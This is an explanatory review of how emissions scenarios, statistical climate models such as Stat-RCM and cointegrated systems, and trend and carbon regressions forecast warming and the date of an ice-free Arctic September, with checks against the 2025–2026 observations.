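Annual emissions in the highest path reach 55 billion tonnes in 2100, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5. The designers call the old high levels "implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Hausfather estimates that real progress explains only about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C difference between SSP5-8.5 and the current-policy path. The rest arises because SSP5-8.5 was never a likely outcome.

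The designers assign no likelihood to any scenario. They warn against treating the medium one as the most likely, and accept that emissions could end up outside the range. But excluding a path as too implausible is a judgement about its probability, and this judgement conflicts with that of the RFF experts. The 95th percentile of the RFF projections is about 73 billion tonnes a year in 2100, well above the 55 billion of the "high" scenario. Interpolating between the totals that Sarofim and colleagues report suggests that about 12% of the RFF paths have higher total emissions over the century than that scenario. Either the experts in 2021 overestimated future fossil fuel use, or the new set leaves out outcomes with roughly a one-in-eight chance.

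Sarofim and colleagues had asked the designers to keep an 8.5 scenario. They agreed that it was improbable for 2100, but calculated a 7% chance that forcing would pass that level by 2150. They also argued that a very warm simulation helps researchers estimate the damage at each degree of warming, regardless of when that warming occurs. This is a good reason to run an extreme path even if it is unlikely.

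### What observed emissions can test

Emissions since 2020 most directly affect the probabilities of the lowest emissions scenarios. SSP1-1.9 assumed steep cuts from 2020 that did not happen. If the 15% probability that Venmans and Carr give SSP1-1.9 were moved to SSP1-2.6, their estimated chance of warming passing 2 °C would rise by about four percentage points, to 65%. The estimated chance of passing 3 °C would hardly change, because neither scenario contributes to it.

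Recent data are much less informative about the top of the range. In 2020 the climate scientist Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues argued that RCP8.5 was still useful because it matched total emissions since 2005 better than the other paths did. Other researchers disputed the comparison, but even a perfect match over those fifteen years would have been weak evidence about whether the world will burn five times as much coal in 2100 as it does today, as RCP8.5 assumes.

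The evidence builds up slowly. Suppose a forecaster thinks emissions are equally likely to grow by 1% a year or stay flat, and that random shocks move them by about 2% in a typical year. After five years with no net growth, the probability of the flat path rises from 50% to 65%, and after ten it reaches 78%. Real evidence is weaker because a new government or technology can change the trend.

The RFF forecast gives a 50% chance that carbon dioxide emissions peak by 2026. The slight fall in fossil emissions projected for 2026 wouldn't confirm a peak, because emissions could still rise above the earlier high in a later year. Even the final outcome won't help judge the experts' skill, since a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens. The width of the RFF range is more informative, because the forecast doesn't reach a 90% chance of a peak until 2070.

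The CMIP7 paths will be even harder to tell apart. They were designed to match observations up to 2023, so past emissions give no reason to favour one over another. The medium and medium-low scenarios then follow the same course until 2040, although warming by the end of the century is 2.9 °C in the medium scenario and 2.3 °C in the medium-low one.

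## A statistical climate model run on a given emissions path

Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Koopman (2024), in *A Statistical Reduced Complexity Climate Model for Probabilistic Analyses and Projections*, built Stat-RCM, a climate model small enough to estimate directly from observations. They estimated it from 64 years of data. The emulators MAGICC and FaIR are also small, but most of their equations have no error terms, so their parameters lack standard errors in the usual statistical sense. Stat-RCM has error terms throughout. Its temperature forecasts are conditional on an emissions path that the user supplies.

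### From emissions to temperature

The chain starts with the carbon budget. C is the carbon in the atmosphere in billions of tonnes, and E is the carbon people emit each year from fossil fuels and land-use change:

dC/dt = E − S_land − S_ocean

The two sinks, S_land and S_ocean, are the carbon that the land and the ocean take up each year. Both have the same form:

S = b(C e^(−cT) − C₀) + error

C₀ is the amount of carbon in the air in 1750, 591 billion tonnes. A positive b means that the sinks take up more as carbon builds up in the air, and a positive c means that they take up less as the temperature T rises. For both sinks, c is estimated at about 0.09. Bennedsen and colleagues describe this as a weakening of roughly 9% per degree, but the 9% applies to the first term, before subtracting C₀. With 1.5 times the pre-industrial carbon in the air, roughly the level in 2022, one degree of warming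 reduces net uptake by about a quarter.

The paper's text describes T in this formula as the surface temperature, but the equations listed for estimation use the temperature of the deep ocean, which has warmed far less. If the code follows those equations, the simulated sinks weaken much more slowly than the text suggests.

The next step converts carbon dioxide into forcing:

F_CO₂ = 5.58 × ln(C/C₀) + error

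A doubling of carbon dioxide therefore adds 3.87 watts per square metre. Bennedsen and colleagues compared this logarithm with other formulas from the literature and found that it had the most support from the data, while a square root fitted significantly worse. But nobody measures carbon dioxide's global forcing directly. The IPCC calculates the series from concentrations, so the test mainly shows that a logarithm is close to the IPCC's own formula.

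The last step is an energy-balance model like the one Sansom and colleagues used, with two boxes instead of three:

H_s dT_s/dt = F − λT_s − γ(T_s − T_d)

H_d dT_d/dt = γ(T_s − T_d)

T_s is the temperature of the surface and upper ocean, and T_d that of the deep ocean. F is the total forcing, λ is the extra heat lost to space per degree of warming, and γ sets how fast heat moves downward. The heat capacities H_s and H_d are about 9 and 266, so the surface makes its initial adjustment to a new forcing within a few years, while the deep ocean takes centuries to adjust.

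The model takes three external inputs: carbon dioxide emissions, forcing from other human sources, and natural forcing from volcanoes and the sun. It treats all three as known exactly, so its standard errors leave out the uncertainty in past forcing. If human-caused forcing were at the bottom of the IPCC's range, each unit of forcing would have to cause about 39% more warming to explain the same temperatures.

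### Estimating what nobody observes directly

Stat-RCM is a state-space model, meaning it has two sets of equations. One set describes how the hidden "true" state of the climate changes from year to year. The other describes each measurement as the hidden value plus noise. The model has six hidden variables and seven observed series, because deep-ocean temperature and ocean heat content are two measurements of the same hidden variable.

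The Kalman filter estimates the hidden values year by year. It predicts the next state from the equations, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and moves the estimate part of the way towards it. How far depends on which is more reliable. Suppose the equations predict 1.28 °C with a standard deviation of 0.03 °C, and the measured temperature is 1.16 °C with noise of 0.09 °C. The filter moves the estimate by

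0.03² ÷ (0.03² + 0.09²) = 0.1

or one tenth of the gap, to 1.27 °C. The standard filter requires linear equations, and the sink and forcing formulas are curved. The extended Kalman filter replaces each curve with a straight line that touches it at the current estimate.

The filter also makes it possible to estimate the parameters. For any set of parameter values, it produces a prediction error for every series in every year, and these errors determine how probable the observed data would be under those values. Bennedsen and colleagues searched for the values that make the data most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) uses similar methods without a physical climate model to estimate the level, speed and acceleration of warming from temperature records.

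### The fit to 1959–2022

The estimate of λ is 1.42, with a standard error of 0.51. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is the IPCC's forcing for that doubling (3.93) divided by λ. Bennedsen and colleagues report a sensitivity of 2.78 °C (standard error 1.03), close to the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C.

That standard error suggests a 90% range of about 1.1 to 4.5 °C. But λ is in the denominator, so errors of the same size in λ change the sensitivity by different amounts depending on their direction. Converting the 90% range for λ directly gives about 1.7 to 6.8 °C, which extends much further above the central estimate than below it.

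Simulations by Bennedsen and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty is larger still. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets from the model with λ set to 1.44, then estimated λ from each. The estimates averaged 2.21, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 1.8 °C instead of 2.7 °C. Their standard deviation was 1.25, more than twice the standard error reported for the real data. A few extreme estimates may account for much of this. Bennedsen and colleagues call the method's performance adequate and mention bias only in the heat capacities, but a tendency to overestimate λ matters more for forecasts because it makes the climate look less sensitive than it is. Sansom and colleagues had warned that energy-balance models have too many parameters to fit easily, even to an experiment with one sudden change in carbon dioxide.

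For 2022, the model estimates the underlying warming since 1850–1900 at 1.27 °C, compared with a measured 1.16 °C. The difference is mostly due to La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, which lowered that year's temperature. The 1.27 °C is the sum of 0.97 °C of warming since 1750 and a fitted offset of 0.30 °C between the 1750 and 1850–1900 baselines. Taken literally, the offset means that 1850–1900 was 0.30 °C colder than 1750, whereas the IPCC assesses that it was about 0.1 °C warmer.

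The offset has a standard error of 0.41 °C, so the data don't determine its sign, but it affects projected warming. With an offset of −0.1 °C, the equations would have to account for 1.37 °C of warming instead of 0.97 °C, which requires a considerably stronger response to forcing. The fitted response is weak on the time scale of this century. Raising the forcing steadily to 3.93 over 70 years in the fitted equations gives about 1.4 °C of warming, which is roughly the model's transient climate response. Boardman and colleagues put the real-world value at about 1.8 °C.

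### The chance of passing 1.5 °C under SSP1-1.9

Bennedsen and colleagues ran the model to 2100 under SSP1-1.9, in which emissions fall fast and eventually become negative. They took the scenario's other human forcing from MAGICC and held natural forcing at its last value, which rules out large eruptions. They simulated 100,000 futures for each of three set-ups, adding one layer of uncertainty each time.

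| What varies between the simulated futures | Chance of passing 1.5 °C at some point in 2023–2100 |
|---|---|
| Physical parameters | about 7% |
| Parameters and shocks to the underlying climate | about 8% |
| Parameters, shocks and year-to-year noise | 90% |

The 7% and 8% are the chances that the underlying level of warming passes 1.5 °C, and the 90% is the chance that the temperature of at least one year does. The shocks add almost nothing because the estimated variance of those that directly affect the surface is close to zero. The model assigns nearly all of the year-to-year variation to the noise in the measurement equation. The paper calls this noise measurement error, but most of it is real variation in temperature, since El Niño years are warmer. In the model, however, this variation does not affect the ocean or the carbon sinks.

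The probability jumps to 90% because any of the 78 years could pass 1.5 °C. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.09 °C (the paper's table labels this figure a variance, but that would make the yearly swings far larger than the observed ones). If the underlying level stayed at 1.3 °C, a single year would have a 1.3% chance of passing 1.5 °C, but the chance of at least one such year in 78 would be 64%. At 1.35 °C, these probabilities are 5% and 98%. A year above 1.5 °C is therefore nearly certain in many futures where the underlying level never reaches 1.5 °C.

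Uncertainty about the underlying level comes mainly from the parameters, as Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Koopman (2022) had already reported in *A New Statistical Reduced Complexity Climate Model*. They call this uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from ignorance about the climate, and call random variation aleatoric. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not stop El Niño from pushing single years over the threshold.

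The 7% is much lower than other estimates for the same path. The IPCC, which uses 20-year averages, judged in 2021 that warming would more likely than not reach 1.5 °C under SSP1-1.9. The weak fitted response probably explains part of the difference. Aerosols may explain some of the rest. The paper describes the other human input for the future as greenhouse gas forcing and does not say whether it includes the loss of aerosol cooling as people burn less coal.

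The parameter layer is also incomplete, because the simulations draw new values for nine physical parameters but hold the baseline offset at 0.30 °C. An error in the offset is probably accompanied by an opposite error in the response, so drawing both together would keep the simulated level for 2022 near 1.27 °C while letting later warming vary. It isn't clear whether that would widen or narrow the range in 2100.

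### What the validation tests

To validate the model, Bennedsen and colleagues fed in the realised emissions and forcings for 1959–2022 and simulated those years without correcting the model towards the observations. The simulations closely resembled the record, but the team had fitted the parameters to the same years, so this was not an out-of-sample test. A model with too weak a response and a compensating offset would match the record just as well.

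The model's one-year-ahead errors for temperature look like random noise, as they should. Its errors for the land sink remain correlated over several years, which suggests that the sink formula leaves out some slow process.

Nobody appears to have published an out-of-sample test of Stat-RCM since. An obvious test would be to fit the model to data up to 2000 and run it on the realised drivers from then on. As a small check, measured warming in 2024 was about 1.5 °C, while the model's underlying level would have been about 1.3 °C. The gap of 0.2 °C is more than two standard deviations of the noise and has a probability of little more than 1% under the model. This is weak evidence, because 2024 stands out for being so warm, but it points to the same problem as the low transient response.

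### Energy-balance models as regressions

Two unrelated trending series can correlate strongly by chance, so econometricians check for cointegration before relying on a regression of one on the other. A series is integrated if it is a running sum of random shocks, so that it wanders without returning to a fixed level. Two integrated series x and y are cointegrated if some combination y − βx does not wander. *Estimating Earth's Temperature Response with Transformed and Augmented OLS* (2026) interprets this combination for climate as forcing minus λ times surface temperature, which is the net energy that the climate system absorbs and stays bounded even as forcing and temperature both drift upwards.

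Climate researchers had criticised cointegration for lacking a physical justification, according to *Econometric models of climate systems* (2015), an early version of work by the economist Felix Pretis. Pretis (2020), in *Econometric modelling of climate systems*, supplied one by showing that a two-box energy-balance model is mathematically equivalent to a cointegrated system. Rearranging Stat-RCM's two temperature equations, with a time step of one year, shows why:

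change in T_s = (1/H_s)(F − λT_s) − (γ/H_s)(T_s − T_d)

change in T_d = (γ/H_d)(T_s − T_d)

F − λT_s and T_s − T_d are the cointegrating combinations. Their coefficients are the speeds at which each temperature moves to restore the balance. With Stat-RCM's estimates, the deep ocean closes about 0.5% of its temperature gap with the surface each year. Regressing changes in temperature on the previous year's imbalances therefore estimates the physical parameters of an energy-balance model.

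Climate Econometrics' *Bridging the Gap* (2019) reports that Pretis used this equivalence to estimate a climate sensitivity of 2.13 °C. He found that the parameters became very uncertain once he allowed for the breaks that volcanic eruptions cause in the data. He also found that earlier statistical estimates of warming may have been too low because of faults in the models' form, such as leaving out heat exchange with the ocean.

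Castle, Doornik and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Climate Change Using a Multivariate Cointegrated System*, extended the approach to sea ice and sea level and estimated the sensitivity at 2.6 °C. They calculated it from a version of the model without breaks in trend, where λ is 1.42. In the version they use for forecasting, two breaks in trend account for part of the warming, and the corresponding coefficient is 3.07, which on its own would imply a sensitivity of 1.2 °C. Other researchers argue that temperature and forcing are not integrated but follow steady trends with occasional breaks. Whether the series are integrated affects the statistical tests and standard errors, but the energy-balance equations hold either way.

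Castle and colleagues tested their system over a longer period than anyone has tested Stat-RCM. They estimated its parameters from data up to 1993 and forecast the next 30 years, using the actual natural forcing and El Niño index but letting the model generate greenhouse-gas forcing itself. The typical temperature error was 0.07 °C, compared with 0.49 °C for a forecast of no change. But they had used data up to 2023 to choose the form of the model, including a break in trend in 1992, just before the test began. The forecast error is even slightly smaller than the model's typical one-year error on the data used to fit it (0.08 °C), which suggests that hindsight improved the forecast.

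Stat-RCM keeps its equations the same until 2100. Castle and colleagues add an uncertainty layer for breaks in the equations, which shows how much wider the forecast range becomes if breaks occur as often and are as large as in the past. By the end of the century, this layer is far wider than those for random errors and parameters.

Phella, Gabriel and Martins (2025), in *Taking the Highway or the Green Road?*, tested a related model, a vector autoregression, in which each variable depends on the recent past of all the others. They forecast temperature one year ahead for 2016–2023, with greenhouse gases following a high-emissions scenario:

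| Forecast | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on past temperatures and realised drivers | 0.0191 | 0.14 °C |
| Past temperatures only | 0.0201 | 0.14 °C |
| Vector autoregression, no scenario | 0.0211 | 0.15 °C |
| Vector autoregression, given the scenario | 0.0244 | 0.16 °C |
| Average of physical climate models | 0.0301 | 0.17 °C |

By these figures, Phella and colleagues' method did slightly worse than standard statistical alternatives, and using the scenario increased its error. They conclude that it does at least as well as the alternatives, but acknowledge that eight forecasts are too few to rank the methods. Because the forecasts are for one year ahead, the test also depends mostly on El Niño and hardly at all on how the climate responds to emissions.

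### When a driver can be taken as given

Stat-RCM takes emissions as given and calculates temperature. Other economists take temperature as given and calculate its effect on the economy. Climate Econometrics' *A tale of two sides* (2021) points out that both can't be entirely right, because human activity and the climate affect each other. The question is whether the feedback is large enough to spoil a particular forecast. Pretis (2021), in *Exogeneity in climate econometrics*, applies three conditions from econometrics:

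- Weak exogeneity allows a researcher to estimate the response to a driver without also modelling the driver.
- Strong exogeneity also requires that the outcome does not feed back into the driver. Conditional forecasts need this.
- Super-exogeneity requires that the response itself stays the same when policy or some other shock changes the driver's course. For the physical climate, Pretis describes this as a "no-tipping point" condition.

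Feedback from temperature to emissions matters for a conditional forecast. Suppose rapid warming frightens governments into cutting emissions. Low emissions would then be more common in worlds where the climate responds strongly, so the warming found among low-emissions futures would be higher than the warming a modeller gets by imposing low emissions on a typical climate. The higher figure is what we should expect if we see emissions fall, while the lower one is an estimate of what cutting emissions would achieve. The two agree only if temperature does not influence emissions.

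Volcanic and solar forcing clearly meet the condition of no feedback, but carbon dioxide concentrations do not, because warming weakens the sinks that remove the gas. Stat-RCM handles this correctly by calculating concentrations from emissions. Its treatment of other human forcing is more doubtful, because every simulated future has the same path of non-CO₂ forcing however warm it becomes, even though warmer wetlands, for example, give off more methane.

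Castle and colleagues let greenhouse-gas forcing respond to temperature and sea ice in their main forecast, which extends past behaviour and reaches 3.4 °C in 2100. To forecast under a scenario, they switch this feedback off and impose the scenario's path. Phella and colleagues instead leave the feedback on and ask which combination of shocks would produce the scenario's concentrations. Under their low-emissions path, forecast temperatures start higher than with no scenario and become clearly lower only around 2047. They attribute the high start to a jump between the last observed concentrations and the scenario's first values, and tell readers to disregard it. Their method relies on past correlations between all the variables, so an abrupt change in one can shift the others in ways that make no physical sense.

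Even without feedback, the fitted response may change when the driver does. Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, show this with artificial data. An outcome depends on a policy variable with a coefficient of 0.5 and on its own previous value with a coefficient of 0.3. Raising the policy variable by 2 should raise the outcome by 1 at once and eventually by about 1.4. They then lower the policy coefficient just enough to cancel the policy's effect, as might happen if people evaded a lockdown. The model still forecasts a clear difference between the scenarios when the real difference is zero, and even a perfect fit to past data could not have revealed the error.

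They also show that, in a simple linear model, testing whether two scenarios differ significantly adds no information, because the difference is significant whenever the policy coefficient was significant in the original fit, however small the change in policy. With several drivers, the scenario must also account for the links between them. For example, closing coal plants cuts both carbon dioxide and cooling aerosols, so a modeller who changes only carbon dioxide will get the wrong difference between scenarios.

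Conditions under SSP1-1.9 differ greatly from those of 1959–2022, when the concentration of carbon dioxide rose throughout. Stat-RCM's sink formula depends only on the current concentration and temperature, so if the carbon in the air fell from 1.5 to 1.4 times the pre-industrial amount, the modelled sinks would still remove at least three quarters as much each year as before. Real oceans and forests respond to how much carbon they have already absorbed, and the IPCC projects that under SSP1-1.9 they will together become a weak source of carbon by 2100. Stat-RCM therefore probably removes too much carbon late in the century, which would bias its temperatures for 2100 downwards more than its estimate of the peak. Bennedsen and colleagues acknowledge that the historical record contains only a weak signal of how warming affects the sinks, and suggest also fitting the model to the output of large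 climate models.

The cointegrated system of Castle and colleagues errs in the other direction, if the IPCC's ranges are right:

| Scenario | Warming in 2050: IPCC 90% range | Castle and colleagues | Warming in 2100: IPCC 90% range | Castle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-2.6 | 1.4–2.2 °C | 2.1 °C | 1.3–2.3 °C | 2.5 °C |
| SSP2-4.5 | 1.6–2.4 °C | 2.4 °C | 2.1–3.6 °C | 3.7 °C |
| SSP3-7.0 | 1.7–2.6 °C | 2.6 °C | 3.1–5.0 °C | 5.2 °C |
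| SSP5-8.5 | 1.9–2.9 °C | 2.7 °C | 3.6–6.2 °C | 6.0 °C |

Castle and colleagues attribute their high figures to the warm years since 2015, which the IPCC's projections did not include. That can't be the whole explanation for SSP1-2.6, where the IPCC's range hardly changes after 2050 but their forecast rises by another 0.4 °C. Their model and Stat-RCM have similar climate sensitivities and both reproduce the past closely, yet for low emissions their model projects higher temperatures than the IPCC does, and Stat-RCM projects lower ones. The observations both models use contain no long period of falling carbon dioxide that could show which projection is more accurate.

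## When Arctic summer sea ice will disappear

Arctic sea ice shrinks to a minimum each September and grows back over the winter. Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million km² of ice remains, since thick ice along the coasts of Greenland and Canada may outlast the rest. Climate-model ensembles and statistical models have produced dates for this threshold that are decades apart.

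Satellites have measured the ice since late 1978, recording what share of each cell in a grid is frozen. Sea ice extent is the full area of all cells at least 15% covered by ice. Sea ice area counts only the frozen part of those cells, so it is always smaller.

### A trend for each month

Diebold and Rudebusch (2020), in *Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic*, fitted trends to monthly extents from November 1978 to October 2019. Both are economists, and their model contains no physics and no drivers, only time. For each calendar month it has the form

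extent = δ + γt + αt² + error

where t counts months from the start of the record. About 73% of one month's error carries over to the next.

With α set to zero, the trend is a straight line. The September line starts at 7.80 million km² and falls by 0.0069 million km² a month, so it reaches zero after about 1,130 months, just after 2072.

A falling line eventually drops below zero, but ice extent cannot. Diebold and Rudebusch therefore apply the equation to "shadow ice", which can be negative, and set actual extent to the shadow value or zero, whichever is larger. They took the idea from models of interest rates near zero. Negative shadow ice is a rough measure of the extra heat in the ocean once the ice has gone. If a cold spell raises shadow extent from −1 million to −0.7 million km², the sea stays open because the water must lose its extra heat before ice can form. A model that reset the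 value to zero every month would let ice return too easily. Using shadow ice affects how long the Arctic stays ice-free but not when extent first drops below 1 million km², because shadow ice and actual ice are identical above zero.

They then let the trends curve. Two standard criteria, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, favoured more curvature in August to October than in the other months. In the version they used for forecasting, September ice shrinks by about 0.3 million km² per decade in 1979 and 1.5 million per decade in 2026. It falls below 1 million km² in 2039.

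The probability of first crossing a threshold in a given year is the share of 10,000 simulated futures that first crossed it that year. The simulations used randomly drawn parameters and monthly shocks.

| September extent falls to | Median year of first crossing | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million km² | 2033 | 2030–2039 |
| 1 million km² | 2039 | not reported |
| Zero | 2044 | 2039–2053 |

The chance of a first ice-free September during the 2030s came out at almost 60%.

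These ranges are narrow partly because internal variability fades quickly in the model. Each month, 73% of a shock carries over to the next, so only about 2% remains after a year. The model therefore leaves out the slow fluctuations that the Pacific and Atlantic can cause over decades. If such a fluctuation sped up ice loss during part of the record, the fitted trend includes the extra loss and extends it into the future.

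### The gap with the CMIP5 averages

Diebold and Rudebusch compared these dates with those implied by the average September extent in CMIP5 models. The average falls to 1 million km² in 2068 under RCP8.5 and in 2089 under RCP6.0, and stays above that level until after 2100 under RCP4.5. In 2019 the averages were already about 1 million km² above the statistical trend.

The comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because the date when the average of many runs crosses a threshold differs from the average date when individual runs cross it. A single run can dip below 1 million km² in one unusually warm summer, long before the smoothed average does. Ice area also cannot fall below zero, so a few models with far too much ice keep the average up after the others have lost theirs. If half the models have no ice and half have 3 million km², the average is 1.5 million km², which is still above the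 threshold.

Other researchers have kept only the models that reproduce past ice well. Their dates for the first ice-free September run from the 2040s to the 2060s, roughly a decade later than the trend model's. But Diebold and Rudebusch cite a 2017 study by Rosenblum and Eisenman, who found that models with realistic ice loss tend to simulate too much global warming, which may be why their ice loss matches observations.

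### Ice loss per tonne of carbon dioxide

A trend in time gives the same date whatever happens to emissions. Diebold and Rudebusch (2023), in *Climate Models Underestimate the Sensitivity of Arctic Sea Ice to Carbon Emissions*, replaced time with the carbon dioxide that people have emitted from fossil fuels since 1850:

ice area = α + β × (cumulative emissions − their 1979–2019 average)

This version uses sea ice area rather than extent. The satellites cannot observe a circle around the pole, so the area of that circle is added throughout.

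| 1979–2019 | September | Annual average | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice lost per tonne of CO₂ | 2.89 m² | 2.00 m² | 1.30 m² |
| Share of variance explained | 83% | 90% | 71% |
| Cumulative CO₂ at which 1 million km² remains (billion tonnes) | 2,287 | 5,403 | 10,713 |

At average cumulative emissions of about 1,047 billion tonnes, the fitted September sea ice area is 4.59 million km². Another 3.59 million km² must melt before only 1 million remains. At 2.89 m² of ice lost per tonne, that takes a further 1,240 billion tonnes, which puts the September threshold at 2,287 billion. By 2019 people had emitted 1,648 billion.

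The forecast date depends on the emissions path used to reach this total. Diebold and Rudebusch get 2034 under SSP2-4.5 and 2032 under SSP3-7.0. Both dates look slightly early even if the regression is right. Reaching the threshold in 2034 requires about 43 billion tonnes a year from 2020, but fossil emissions have averaged about 37 billion. Total emissions including land use, which the regression leaves out, are close to 43 billion, so Diebold and Rudebusch may have combined a fossil-only threshold with an all-sources path. At roughly today's rate of 38 billion tonnes a year, cumulative emissions would reach the threshold in 2036.

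Measuring sea ice by area instead of extent also gives an earlier date. Area is about 70% of extent, so when area falls to 1 million km², extent is still around 1.4 million km². Extent would fall to 1 million km² about three years later.

Ice loss accelerated partly because annual emissions were rising. If emissions now stay near 38 billion tonnes a year, the regression gives a steady loss of 0.11 million km² a year. In the curved trend, the annual loss rises from 0.15 million km² in 2026 to 0.19 million km² by 2039, as if emissions were still growing fast.

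Like other fitted responses, the coefficient may not hold when carbon dioxide departs from its past trend. It also includes the effects of methane, aerosols and other drivers that changed alongside carbon dioxide. Diebold and Rudebusch tested the fitted line for a break in 2000 and found none. That test could easily miss a change around 2007, because the years after 2000 include both the fastest losses and the beginning of the slowdown.

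### Whether climate models respond too weakly

Diebold and Rudebusch fitted the same line to the output of climate models. In 32 of 37 CMIP5 models, September ice responded less to emissions than in the observations, and the typical loss was about 2 m² per tonne. Thirty of the 37 also had too much ice at average emissions. Only two CMIP5 models, CNRM-CM5 and HadGEM2-CC, and none of 29 CMIP6 models fell within the 95% region for the observed level and slope together.

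Across six models, the typical error in the amount of ice shrank from 0.77 million km² in the CMIP5 versions to −0.23 million km² in their successors, but the typical shortfall in sensitivity grew from 0.87 to 0.98 m² per tonne. Two of the successors, CanESM5 and IPSL-CM6A-LR, overcorrected and lost too much ice per tonne.

Researchers often correct such errors by shifting a model's output to match the observed average. Diebold and Rudebusch applied this correction, and another that also adjusts the variance, to ten runs of a German model, MPI-ESM1-2-LR. The average amount of ice then matched observations, but the ice still responded far too weakly to each tonne of emissions. A corrected model may therefore match the observed average and still give a date decades too late.

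They conclude that the models miss some of the physics, possibly by making summer meltwater ponds too reflective or by underestimating the increase in infrared radiation reaching the ice. They largely dismiss internal variability as an explanation because repeated runs of one model gave similar slopes.

Their own figures suggest that variability matters more than this. The observed slope has a standard error of 0.21 m² per tonne, calculated as if each year's deviation from the line were independent. Slopes from runs of the same CMIP6 model, which differ only in internal variability, typically have a standard deviation of 0.59, nearly three times as large. The shortfall of 0.98 is 4.7 standard errors but only about 1.7 of these standard deviations, so a typical CMIP6 model would produce a slope as steep as the observed one in perhaps one run in 20. This is still evidence against the models,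 but much weaker evidence than the 95% regions imply.

### The pause since 2005

September ice has declined little since the mid-2000s. In *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, England, Polvani and colleagues (2025) found losses of 0.35 and 0.29 million km² per decade for 2005–2024 in two satellite datasets, neither significantly different from zero. The fastest 20-year decline, in 1993–2012, was four to five times as large. The slowdown appears in every month and in estimates of ice volume.

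To find out how unusual this is, England and colleagues used every CMIP5 and CMIP6 model with at least ten runs under the same drivers. They compared each run's 2005–2024 trend with the observed one. On average, nearly 20% of runs showed a smaller loss than observed. The share varied from zero to about 40% between models, so the average depends on which models contributed to this ensemble of opportunity, as with temperature. The average hardly changed when they kept only models with realistic ice or realistic climate sensitivity.

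The two models with no such pauses, UKESM1-0-LL and CanESM5-1, both warm strongly in response to carbon dioxide. When the response is stronger, internal variability has to cancel more forced ice loss to produce a pause, so a pause of this length is some evidence against a very strong response.

England and colleagues then followed the runs with a pause into the future. The pause had a nearly one in two chance of lasting another five years and a one in four chance of lasting another ten, though these chances varied by about 25 percentage points either way between models. Both fit a constant chance of about 13% a year that the pause ends. At that rate, if the pause was still under way in September 2026, it would have about a two-thirds chance of lasting until 2029 and a one-third chance of lasting until 2034.

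In the models, ice loss also speeds up after a pause ends. Over the following five years, it exceeded the long-term rate by about 0.6 million km² per decade. A pause can delay the first ice-free September, but in these models it has little lasting effect. Runs with a pause had 0.6 million km² more ice in 2025 than those without, but most of this difference vanished within ten years.

### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

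The two summers since then continued the pattern. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) reported a minimum extent of 4.60 million km² for each, tied with 2008 and 2010 for tenth lowest, in *2025 Arctic sea ice minimum squeezes into the ten lowest minimums* (2025) and *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026). The 20 lowest minimums on record all occurred in the last 20 years, so the ice has not recovered to its earlier level.

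Weather may have limited sea ice loss in 2026. The summer was cool and stormy over the Arctic Ocean, even though global temperatures were at or near record highs from June to August, according to NSIDC's *"Stranger Things" in the 2026 Arctic* (2026).

Winter extent, by contrast, fell sharply in the 2025 season. Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026), in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, averaged it over November to January, when the ice grows, and over February and March, when it peaks. Both averages fell to record lows that season, with the largest one-year drops in the satellite record. In the 2026 season the growth-period average fell again, to 11.3 million km², while the peak-period average rose slightly to its second-lowest value. With these two seasons included, the 20-year winter decline is statistically significant again.

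Chan and colleagues looked for similar drops in CMIP6 runs at a comparable level of Arctic warming. The observed fall in the winter peak was outside the range that covers 95% of modelled changes, though some runs had falls as large. The ice in those runs then recovered a little but did not return to its previous level. From these runs, they estimated that the 20-year decline in the winter peak has a more than 75% chance of remaining significant in each year to 2030. This estimate is rough because only 13 modelled events resembled the observed drop in the peak.

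The pause covered the whole year in the data to 2024, but it therefore no longer does. Two winters with exceptionally low ice extent were followed by summers with the same unremarkable minimum, so winter extent is evidently a poor guide to how much ice survives until September.

### Testing the forecasts against 2026

Evaluating the two trend equations at September 2026 (month 575) tests them out of sample, seven years after the data end. The CMIP5 figure below is interpolated along a straight line from 5.1 million km² in 2019, about 1 million above the statistical trend, to 1 million in 2068.

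| September 2026 | Extent (million km²) |
|---|---|
| Curved trend | 3.1 |
| Straight trend | 3.8 |
| CMIP5 average under RCP8.5 | about 4.5 |
| Observed minimum | 4.6 |

The trends are for the monthly average, which cannot be below the month's lowest day, so the curved trend was too low for 2026 by at least 1.5 million km². The trend's 95% interval first includes zero shortly before 2040, when its central forecast is about 0.9 million km², which implies a standard error of about 0.45 million km². The standard error grows with time, so the 2026 forecast had a smaller one and missed by more than three standard errors.

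The straight line came closer to the 2026 extent than the curved trend did, although one of the two selection criteria had ranked it last of six versions. The CMIP5 average, which Diebold and Rudebusch called a possibly "misleading guide" for policy, was closest. One year's extent cannot show that the models respond correctly, and a model with too much ice and too weak a response could match 2026 by luck. But the curved trend now looks very doubtful. To reach 1 million km² by 2039, the ice would have to decline by 2.8 million km² per decade, about twice the fastest 20-year rate on record, although a single very low year could cross the threshold with a slower decline.

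The carbon regression can be tested with realised emissions instead of a scenario. Adding about 260 billion tonnes for 2020–2026 brings the total to roughly 1,910 billion, so the predicted September area is

4.59 − 0.00289 × (1,910 − 1,047) ≈ 2.1 million km²

The scatter around the line and the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 3.0 million.

The predicted 2.1 million km² is an area, while the observed 4.6 million km² is an extent, so the observation has to be converted to area before the two can be compared. In 2019 the fitted area was 2.85 million km² and the fitted extent 4.1 million, a ratio of 0.70. Applying that ratio to the 2026 extent gives an estimated area of 3.2 million km², 1.1 million above the prediction and just outside the interval. NSIDC described a loose ice pack on the Atlantic side that year, so the true ratio may have been lower. At a ratio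 of 0.6, the area would be 2.8 million km², which is inside the interval. For the prediction itself to be right, ice would have to have covered less than half of the area counted as extent.

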